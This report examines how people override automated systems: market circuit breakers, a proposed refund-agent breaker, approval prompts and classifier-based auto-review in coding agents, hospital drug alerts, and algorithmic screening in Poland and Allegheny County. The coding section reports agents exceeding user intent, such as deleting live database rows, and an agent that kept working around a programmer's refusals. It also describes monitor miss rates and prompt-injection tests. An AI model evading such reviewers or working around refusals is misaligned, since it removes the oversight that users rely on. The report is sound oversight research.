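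*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a trading halt. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school, investors become less willing to hold shares as a halt approaches, because during the halt they can't sell their shares or respond to news. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings it closer to the threshold and makes the halt more likely.

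The model's predictions broadly match data from 2013 to 2020 on S&P 500 futures, contracts whose price follows the index. As the market approached the threshold for a halt, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased. The data are weaker evidence than the model about the cause, because a fast-falling market tends to be volatile even without a threshold. Chen and colleagues also find that halts can make investors better or worse off overall.

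China's experience fits the theory. In January 2016 it introduced a trading halt triggered by a 5% fall. The halt took effect on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. Wang, Kim and colleagues also judge those halts a failure in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, told Vereckey that a volatile market like China's needs a wider threshold than the US market does.

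The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%, but two near misses are not much evidence. The World Federation of Exchanges reports in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that traders held back before the March halts instead of rushing to sell, but the federation is the exchanges' own industry group.

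Results for limits on individual prices are also mixed. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites evidence of a magnet effect in Taiwan and Korea but of a reversal in US Treasury bond futures, and reports no consensus. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) argues that trading instead calms down near the limit. The magnet effect is therefore a plausible risk, particularly with tight thresholds, but researchers haven't shown that it is general.

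A different trigger might reduce it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in theory that a halt triggered by volatility instead of price has milder side effects. Chen also recommends looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working. He saw no obvious signs of this in March 2020, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

### How far the analogy goes

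With preset thresholds, nobody has to take the blame for stopping. Nobody had to justify halting the whole US stock market one second after it opened on 16 March. At Knight, disconnecting SMARS would have meant stopping a system that handled at least 1% of US share trading, before anyone knew what was wrong. With an enforced limit, Knight would have decided in advance when to stop it.

Short halts also cause little disruption because everyone knows when trading will resume. The four halts in March 2020 stopped trading for an hour in total. If an AI agent has no restart rule, a clerk may hesitate to stop it, because they may have to find an engineer and a supervisor before it can run again.

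The analogy is weakest on measurement. Everyone can see market prices, which update every second. The retailer has no such figure for how many of its refunds are wrong, and it may take a week to learn about the missing chair. Even a clear signal can mislead, since a sharp fall in prices may reflect real bad news. Order limits are a better model for AI pipelines. Knight could have compared the orders entering and leaving SMARS without knowing the right price of any stock, and a retailer can compare refunds with orders in the same way.

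The magnet effect should matter less for refunds, because customers can't see how close the agent is to a limit. But staff might be able to see it. The software circuit breaker described earlier opened at seven rejections an hour. A clerk about to make the seventh would know that another rejection would stop the agent for everyone, and might approve a doubtful refund instead. A breaker triggered by something clerks don't control would be safer.

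### A breaker for the refund agent

The retailer can start by blocking a second refund for the same complaint and sending any refund above $500 to a clerk. These limits on single refunds would not stop the faulty update that makes 40% of refunds wrong, because each $240 refund looks normal. To stop it, the retailer needs a breaker that monitors many refunds together.

Suppose 20% of refunds normally cover a whole order, and the faulty update makes the agent refund the whole order when only one item is broken, as in the lamp case. The share of whole-order refunds then rises to about 52%. The breaker opens when at least 25 of the last 50 refunds cover a whole order. If refunds are independent of each other, this would happen by chance at most two or three times a year. After the faulty update, the breaker would open within about 50 decisions, or seven minutes. By then the agent would have made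 about 20 wrong refunds, worth $4,000 in total, compared with $33,000 if it ran for an hour.

The limit is a share, so it still works if the retailer's business doubles, unlike the 1988 thresholds, which were set in points. But it can become outdated as products and customers change. US exchanges must now review their halts whenever the market falls 5%, even if trading doesn't stop. The retailer could likewise review its limit whenever the count reaches 20.

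When the circuit breaker opens, the payment gateway holds all refunds and emails for 15 minutes. This gives a clerk time to reach a screen and spend five minutes reading the ten latest whole-order refunds. During the pause, the agent can keep reading complaints, and clerks can pay urgent refunds by hand. The pause delays about 104 refunds, which costs about $104 if each delay costs $1.

**Restart.** The agent resumes if the clerk finds at most one error among the ten. In normal operation, about 5% of whole-order refunds are wrong, so after a false alarm the agent would resume about 91% of the time, even if the clerk caught every error. With the faulty update, about 78% are wrong, and even a clerk who missed a fifth of the errors would restart the agent by mistake only about once in 1,000 times.

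If no clerk reads the refunds, the agent should stay off, for the same reason it shouldn't restart automatically after a clerk's half-hour stop. The EU's rule on repeated trades is a better model here than a market halt, because a halt ends on schedule, while the EU rule keeps the system off until a designated person turns it back on. After 15 minutes, the software should call a supervisor. If the clerk's check fails, or the breaker opens twice in a day, the agent should stay off until an engineer finds the cause.

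A product recall could also open the breaker, because many customers would correctly receive refunds for whole orders. The clerk would find nothing wrong and restart the agent, but the breaker would soon open again. A supervisor should be able to raise the limit until the end of the day, with a written reason. Clerks shouldn't be able to do this alone, because a higher limit weakens the protection.

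The breaker would miss any fault that leaves the share of whole-order refunds unchanged, such as paying $40 to the wrong customer. The retailer could add a second measure for that, but each measure will cause some false alarms. Clerks would still have to read a sample of ordinary refunds to find the errors that the measures miss.

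## Approval prompts and interruptions in coding agents

Programmers who supervise coding agents, like clerks who check a sample of refunds, can catch only the mistakes they recognise. Coding tools record each approval, rejection and interruption, so there is now a good deal of evidence on how well programmers do this.

### Three ways to supervise an agent

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to move a retailer's customer records to a new database. If the agent needs approval for each action, it shows a prompt and waits before every command that could change something. The programmer can reject a command with a keypress before it has any effect, but may face dozens of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that nobody can start a large task this way and walk away.

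If the programmer approves a plan instead, the agent first reads the code and writes down what it intends to do, such as copying the records, switching the website to the new database and deleting the old one. The programmer answers once, before the agent changes anything. But the agent may still carry out a good plan badly, for example by deleting the old database before the copy is complete.

The programmer can also let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. This takes little effort while the work goes well. But commands take effect before anyone can object, and the programmer has to be watching at the right moment.

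Many people supervise coding agents in more than one way. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who used Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Codex and other agents, then surveyed 115 people. Of the survey respondents, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, 52% said they check the result at the end, 40% said they let the agent run with little monitoring, and 31% said they review its changes step by step.

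### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how the mix changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

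Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the two averages could come from different people, some who have stopped supervising and others who watch closely. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless users changed the settings, so part of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing the settings to suit themselves. People who disliked the agent also probably stopped using it long before session 750.

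Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. In 5%, they changed the requirements. A programmer who stops the agent to run the tests isn't correcting a mistake, so an interruption rate of 9% is not an error rate.

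*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure from an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions, collected from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. They were about ten times as likely to wait for the agent to finish and then object. An AI model labelled about 46% of prompts as containing a correction, a rejection or a report that something didn't work. Objecting after the agent finishes usually takes little effort, because the code hasn't gone live yet. The developers kept only 59% of the code that agents wrote.

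The two sources also disagree about how often the agent stops to ask. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. The developers they studied work on public projects and chose to install a logging tool, so they may not be typical. Even so, Anthropic's finding may not apply as widely as it seemed to.

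### How many actions are irreversible

People could supervise far fewer actions if they only had to approve the irreversible ones. In the same study, Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, people would be asked to approve about one action in 125.

The estimate depends on how Claude classified each call. Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons, and it couldn't tell whether a call was part of a test. Counting calls also gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. Irreversible actions would make up a much larger share of the refund agent's calls, because one of its three commits per decision is an email. Still, irreversible commands were similarly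 rare in the coding logs that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied.

Anthropic also estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls. This is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none. The share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, which had more steps to check.

### Rejecting prompts and rejecting plans

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the starting mode for most individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start in this mode on every plan. New users therefore no longer begin by approving each action, so the February pattern may not describe them.

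Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change by reporting that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many approval prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were fine.

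Users' settings are better evidence that people want to get rid of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% who allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

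This happens across products. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI found a sizable minority of its staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python". In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users of various agents said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking.

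The gap between prompts and plans is harder to interpret. In Claude Code, the option to reject a plan is "No, keep planning", and the user then says what to change, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Many of the 39% are therefore probably revisions of a plan the user mostly liked. People also have stronger views about plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Plans are also easier to judge because they are in ordinary language, while many prompts show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

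Users rejected plans 13 times as often as commands, even though rejecting a plan takes more work, since the user has to write what should change and wait for a new plan. The main reasons are probably that a plan is more likely to contain something the user objects to (a higher q in the threshold formula) and that a bad plan can spoil the whole task (a higher L).

### How automatic review works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process that replaces the person:

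1. Software lets harmless actions, such as reading and searching files, run without review. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect them later through version control. Claude Code ignores broad allow rules like the one for Python, which would let dangerous commands skip the review.
2. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a separate call to a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. This prevents the agent, or a hostile web page it has read, from arguing for approval.
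3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, this step alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the case before deciding. This cuts the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%.
5. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.
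6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running without a user interface, the software ends the process.

The last step is a circuit breaker that returns control to a person. If wrongful blocks were independent, three in a row would almost never happen, and 20 in total would take about 5,000 harmless actions. In practice they probably cluster, because an agent that needs a certain kind of command will try several versions of it. Either way, a prompt after three blocks is a sign to the user that something unusual is happening, unlike an ordinary prompt.

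The second, slower check also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. The full process missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but treated a vague request as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that switching to automatic review is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

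OpenAI's version for Codex reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so a user would have been interrupted three times instead of 720. In synthetic cases where an agent overstepped, the reviewer denied the action 90% of the time. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex stops the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

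The Codex reviewer can also read the results of earlier tool calls, which Anthropic's classifier can't. If the refund agent fetched the customer's message from the mail system, Anthropic's classifier would not receive it and would have no record that the customer had complained only about the lamp. A reviewer with access to the message could catch that mistake, but customers could also put instructions to the reviewer in their complaints.

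### People and the reviewer on the same commands

For its August announcement, Anthropic commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run if the tester approved it. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while automatic review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

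Requiring approval from both the testers and the reviewer would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. If a clerk were as inattentive as these testers, checking an average refund would gain 27 cents before subtracting the cost of reading it, compared with $1.59 at the 80% detection rate assumed earlier.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in coding agents so far, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

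The 13.6% level is less reliable than the decline. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a deleted database, and they may not have known which files mattered. Programmers at work would probably do better. Salerno and colleagues found that 48% of respondents say they read permission requests carefully, but 34% say they have grown less careful over time and 21% say they approve by default. Respondents probably overstate how careful they are.

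In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the reviewer let 11% of the commands through and asks for more independent confirmation. Willison also worries that a project's instructions could tell the agent to run a malicious package before the tests. The command would look like routine setup to both a person and a classifier.

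### Flagged sessions and attack tests

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automatic review in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

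Users were not assigned to these modes at random, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and the share of sessions flagged may differ between modes. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 automatic ones, serious unrequested harm would have shown up in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 automatic ones, and manual approval would look slightly safer. To settle this, Anthropic would have to publish the flagging rates or assign the modes at random.

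Two outside firms tested the reviewer against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review. But only 0.09% succeeded when recent Claude models ran without any review, so this result reflects the models more than the reviewer. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol better show what review can add. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's automatic review, which also keeps the sandbox.

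All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's explanation of why it changed its own product, and Anthropic chose which tests to commission and publish. The best-supported conclusion is that automatic review stops obviously dangerous commands more reliably than users who approve prompts out of habit. How it compares with a programmer who reads only the few prompts that matter is still unknown.

### Independent tests of approval prompts

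Two independent experiments found much better human performance than Anthropic did, under easier conditions.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, but the agent built the file from raw invoices. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When they also saw the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, they approved 33%. When the screen also stated the combined effect of those steps, they approved 24%. Most of the drop came from adding the instruction and log, and the further drop from stating the combined effect could easily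 be chance.

Better prompts took longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the best screen and 16 with the conventional prompt, and volunteers also rejected slightly more of the legitimate requests. If one request in 100 were unsafe and the same rates held, each unsafe action stopped by the best screen would take about an hour and a half of extra reading, and people would reject about 19 more legitimate requests. That is worthwhile to prevent the loss of a database, but not to prevent a $200 overpayment.

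*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who were prompted about every action blocked 60% of the seven. In a second group, a model handled eight routine actions itself and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 54% of the seven, despite having fewer prompts to answer.

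A third group wrote rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people asked to approve every action. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions until the assistant asked. They then approved two thirds of the actions that went too far, though they may have disagreed with Yan about which ones did, since some people would welcome an unexpected lounge pass.

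| Test | How common bad actions were | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding prompts | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, log and combined effect | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |

The tests differ too much for a strict comparison. But inspectors tend to miss rare targets, and bad actions are probably much rarer in real work than six in 12. The two independent experiments were also too short to cause much fatigue. Anthropic's low figure may therefore be closer to everyday use, even though it isn't independent.

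### Why cheap rejection is not enough

In the planted-command test, rejecting a command took no more effort than approving it. By the threshold formula, the testers should have rejected a command at the slightest suspicion, yet they approved 86% of the dangerous ones. An easier "reject" button would not have changed that, because the testers either didn't read the commands or didn't recognise the danger. The effort that mattered was in noticing and understanding the danger. Hossain and colleagues reduced the effort of understanding, and people stopped more bad actions.

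None of these studies varied how easy it was to reject an action while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show that easy overrides make people careless. Claude Code's prompts are easy to reject, but they are also frequent and terse, and the actions are nearly always harmless. Any of these could explain why people click through them. Fewer prompts might not restore people's attention. Yan's participants did no better with ten prompts than with 18, though a programmer who has answered 50 might benefit more from a cut.

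Interruptions depend even more on the user noticing a problem, because the user has to see it while the agent is still working. Stopping Claude Code is easy, but nobody is there to interrupt an agent that runs overnight, so a useful override has to come from approving a plan beforehand, an automatic reviewer, or a review of the finished draft.

### What a rejection covers

A person who rejects an action may mean "not this way" or "not at all", and most prompts don't distinguish the two. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a programmer who had refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer felt that it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach, and showing in the prompt whether an action can be undone. The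 reversal row of a decision log could supply that information.

When Codex's automatic reviewer denies an action, the software tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by other means. OpenAI describes a limited override in which the user picks from a list of up to ten recent denials and approves one exact action for one retry. The reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again.

If the clerk rejects only the $240 refund, the agent could still offer $240 in store credit. If the clerk could instead reject any compensation for the chair, the software could block the refund, the credit and a replacement together. This would take the clerk a few seconds longer, but they wouldn't have to catch the same mistake again in another form.

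## What happens when overriding is made easier or harder

In the closest thing to a direct test of how effort affects overriding, researchers made one kind of override much harder for half of the clinicians at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals in 2006 and 2007.

### A drug warning that took a phone call to override

Patients who take warfarin to prevent blood clots are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a trial of a way to stop clinicians from ordering the two drugs together. Pharmacists at one of the trial hospitals already phoned clinicians who ordered both, but some clinicians went on ordering them, so the trial tested a stronger measure. The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians,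 to two groups. The control group continued to get calls from the pharmacist. In the other group, the ordering software blocked the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". To get past the block, a clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians gave the desired response to 57% of 194 alerts in the group with the block, and to 13.5% of 148 orders in the control group that would have set off the alert. The reordering rate was therefore about 43% with the block and 86% without it. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians facing the block were 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure must describe the odds, because the block cut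 the rate by about half.

The hospitals' ethics board at first questioned whether it was ethical to leave the control group without the new alert. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the board ended the trial after six months because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot in the patients' records that the delays could have caused.

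Strom and Schinnar say that nobody knows whether the alert did more good than harm, because the researchers didn't review what happened to the patients who received both drugs. The block produced about 85 more desired responses than expected at the control group's rate, or roughly 21 for each delayed treatment. The benefit would outweigh the harm if even a few of those 85 responses prevented a serious bleed, but not if clinicians were already watching these patients closely.

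The trial shows that people override much less when it takes more effort, but it does not isolate the effect of effort. The block came with a stern message, which might have changed some clinicians' minds even with an "ignore" button next to it. The control group had phone calls instead of an on-screen alert that was easy to override. The 194 alerts came from only 55 clinicians and concerned 52 patients, so they represent fewer than 194 independent decisions. The effect was strongest in the first three months and declined steadily afterwards, though the groups still differed at the end.

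In this trial, overriding meant going ahead with a risky step. Making the override more burdensome didn't work as it should have for at least four patients. It should have discouraged clinicians with weak reasons and let through those with strong ones, because people need a stronger reason to override when it takes more effort. The retailer faces the same risk if releasing a refund from the fraud check requires a second person. That requirement is a reasonable protection only if the second person is available whenever a customer urgently needs the money.

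### Override rates in hospitals

Most prescribing alerts are far easier to dismiss. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. In the studies that reported an override rate, clinicians overrode a pooled 79.8% of alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. The share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%. A hospital therefore can't tell from an 80% override rate alone whether it has a problem with its doctors or its alerts.

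The most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding, such as "Will monitor", didn't help much. Choosing one from a list takes a second and doesn't commit the clinician to anything the software can check.

Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found eight controlled studies of the same kind of alert, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians changed a prescription, but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The best estimate was a 14% reduction in the odds of a harmful interaction, but the data are compatible with anything from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. Harmful interactions are rare, so even eight studies may have been too few to detect a useful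 effect. Still, the result is a reason not to treat fewer overrides as a success in itself.

An override rate can also change when overriding is no harder than before. At the specialist hospital in Shanghai with the three alert levels described earlier, pharmacists revised the dosing rules for a nasal spray for children in April 2024. The system had been flagging two to four of these prescriptions a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, doctors changed or withdrew 85% of the prescriptions flagged for this reason. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that the share of all flagged prescriptions that the system stopped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, then drifted back to 33% by December. In May the doctors received a large number of alerts that they agreed with and could easily act on, so they may have been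 no more careful than in March.

The type of error mattered as much as the form of the alert. The system stopped 68% of prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those flagged because the drug didn't suit the diagnosis. Changing the number in a dose is easier than choosing another treatment. Doctors may also have had good reasons for prescribing the drug that the software's rules didn't cover.

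### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

A doctor who overrides an alert continues with their own plan, but Polish employment offices had to replace a decision that an algorithm had already made about someone else. Between 2014 and 2019, the offices used the algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third of people fell into the third profile, which gave them access to almost no help, and they had no right of appeal.

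The algorithm scored answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. The counsellor could then change the resulting profile. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite 2015 ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. The share was higher in other counts, but still below 4%. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how to do it but seldom did.

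The procedure was part of the reason. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. The ministry could inspect these records. Accepting the computer's result required no explanation, so a counsellor who disagreed with it took on extra work and the risk of having to defend the decision.

Counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and in December of that year the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. Taking one minute to write a justification would have made the interview about a fifth longer. The ministry kept the scoring secret until a court ruled against it in 2016, and this secrecy presumably made it harder for counsellors to work out why a profile looked wrong.

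A later article, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), attributes the counsellors' reluctance to override the algorithm to policy and to how the offices were organised, including electronic surveillance, management and working conditions. Many counsellors were critical of the algorithm, so the low override rate was not a sign that they trusted it.

Counsellors could also influence the result without overriding it. The questions sounded open-ended, but the counsellor had to choose from fixed answers that the unemployed person couldn't see. Homelessness was not on the list of obstacles to finding work, so one counsellor chose "too much competition" for homeless people if the main problem seemed to be that employers wanted an address. Some counsellors decided in advance that a homeless person belonged in the third profile and made sure that the person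 ended up there, whatever the score would have been. *Profiling the unemployed* describes others who adjusted the profile to suit what the person wanted. Many counsellors, though, treated the computer's decision as final.

Changing an input is one of the overrides that Herrmann describes. But nobody counted these changes, so the true rate at which counsellors substituted their own judgement was higher than 0.58%. Unlike open overrides, the hidden ones left no recorded explanation that a supervisor could check, and they made it look as if the algorithm had reached the result by itself. If many counsellors had openly corrected the profiles of homeless people, the ministry would have had evidence that its list of answers was incomplete.

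An organisation that makes overrides burdensome may record fewer of them without staff following the AI's decisions any more often. For example, a refund clerk who has to justify every rejection of the agent's proposed refund might learn to edit the order notes until the agent proposes the right amount. The refund would then be correct, but the log would show a successful decision by the agent.

### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

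Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode far more often, even though they needed a supervisor's approval. They decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

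After the launch, staff discovered that a fault had been feeding the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros where the records contained something else. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. This let them study overrides of real errors, which would have been unethical to introduce on purpose.

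Workers overrode the "mandatory" label, by not sending the case for investigation, in 34% of the cases that carried it and in 43% of those where the label was a mistake. They also caught scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators opened or continued services for more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15% of those in the second.

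These overrides probably protected some children, but the comparison doesn't prove that workers noticed faulty scores. Workers who ignored the score and relied on the call and the family's records would also have investigated more of the cases that deserved a higher score. Consistent with this, workers investigated about the same share of the cases that should have been mandatory, whatever score they saw. But they didn't ignore the tool altogether, since the share of these high-risk cases that they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it.

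An "erroneous" score here is one that differs from what the algorithm would have produced with the right inputs, which doesn't necessarily mean it was wrong about the child. Of the wrongly labelled cases, 57% still led to an investigation, which can be a serious intrusion for a family, although some of those cases may have deserved one.

The study didn't compare workers who needed approval with workers who didn't, so it can't show how many overrides the requirement prevented. It does show that people can keep using an override regularly even when it is moderately burdensome. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest three reasons. Workers could still open the original records, which contained the correct information even when the tool had misread it. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. They also saw only a score, without an explanation that might have discouraged them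 from looking further. Workers hired later, who have never done the job without the tool, might not do as well.

Allegheny workers had to persuade a supervisor to override a high-risk label, and they overrode 34% of them. Polish counsellors had only to type a justification, but they overrode just 0.58% of all profiles. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because they cover different sets of cases, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the effort of the override alone. Allegheny workers also had a second source of information and experience in interpreting it, while Polish counsellors had about five minutes and could not see the formula.

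### The andon cord

Car factories provide a well-known example of a cheap override that people in one plant used constantly and people in another hardly used at all. An andon cord hangs beside the assembly line, and any worker who spots a fault can pull it. Schifferes (2007), in *The triumph of lean production*, a BBC report from Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, describes a worker who pulled it over a badly fitting seatbelt. Workers there pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* quotes the rest of the comparison from the same report: at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, workers pulled it twice a week. (A later post on the blog dates the report to 2008, but it appeared on 27 February 2007.)

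Not all of the 2,000 pulls stopped the line. A pull turns on a light and a sound that call a team leader, while the line keeps moving to the end of the current work cycle. This gives the leader perhaps five to 30 seconds, according to Lean Blog (2026), which draws on a handbook by Liker and Meier. If the leader and the worker fix the fault in that time, as they usually do, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Toyota UK's *Andon* confirms that the line stops only if the problem remains.

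Toyota's 1992 booklet explained that the delay gives the supervisor time to help and keeps the different parts of the factory in step if the line does have to stop, according to Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). A worker who pulls the cord doesn't have to be sure that the fault is worth stopping the line for, because a second person shares that decision. A false alarm takes a few seconds of a leader's time. In the override threshold, both c and f are small, so it makes sense to pull the cord on a slight suspicion.

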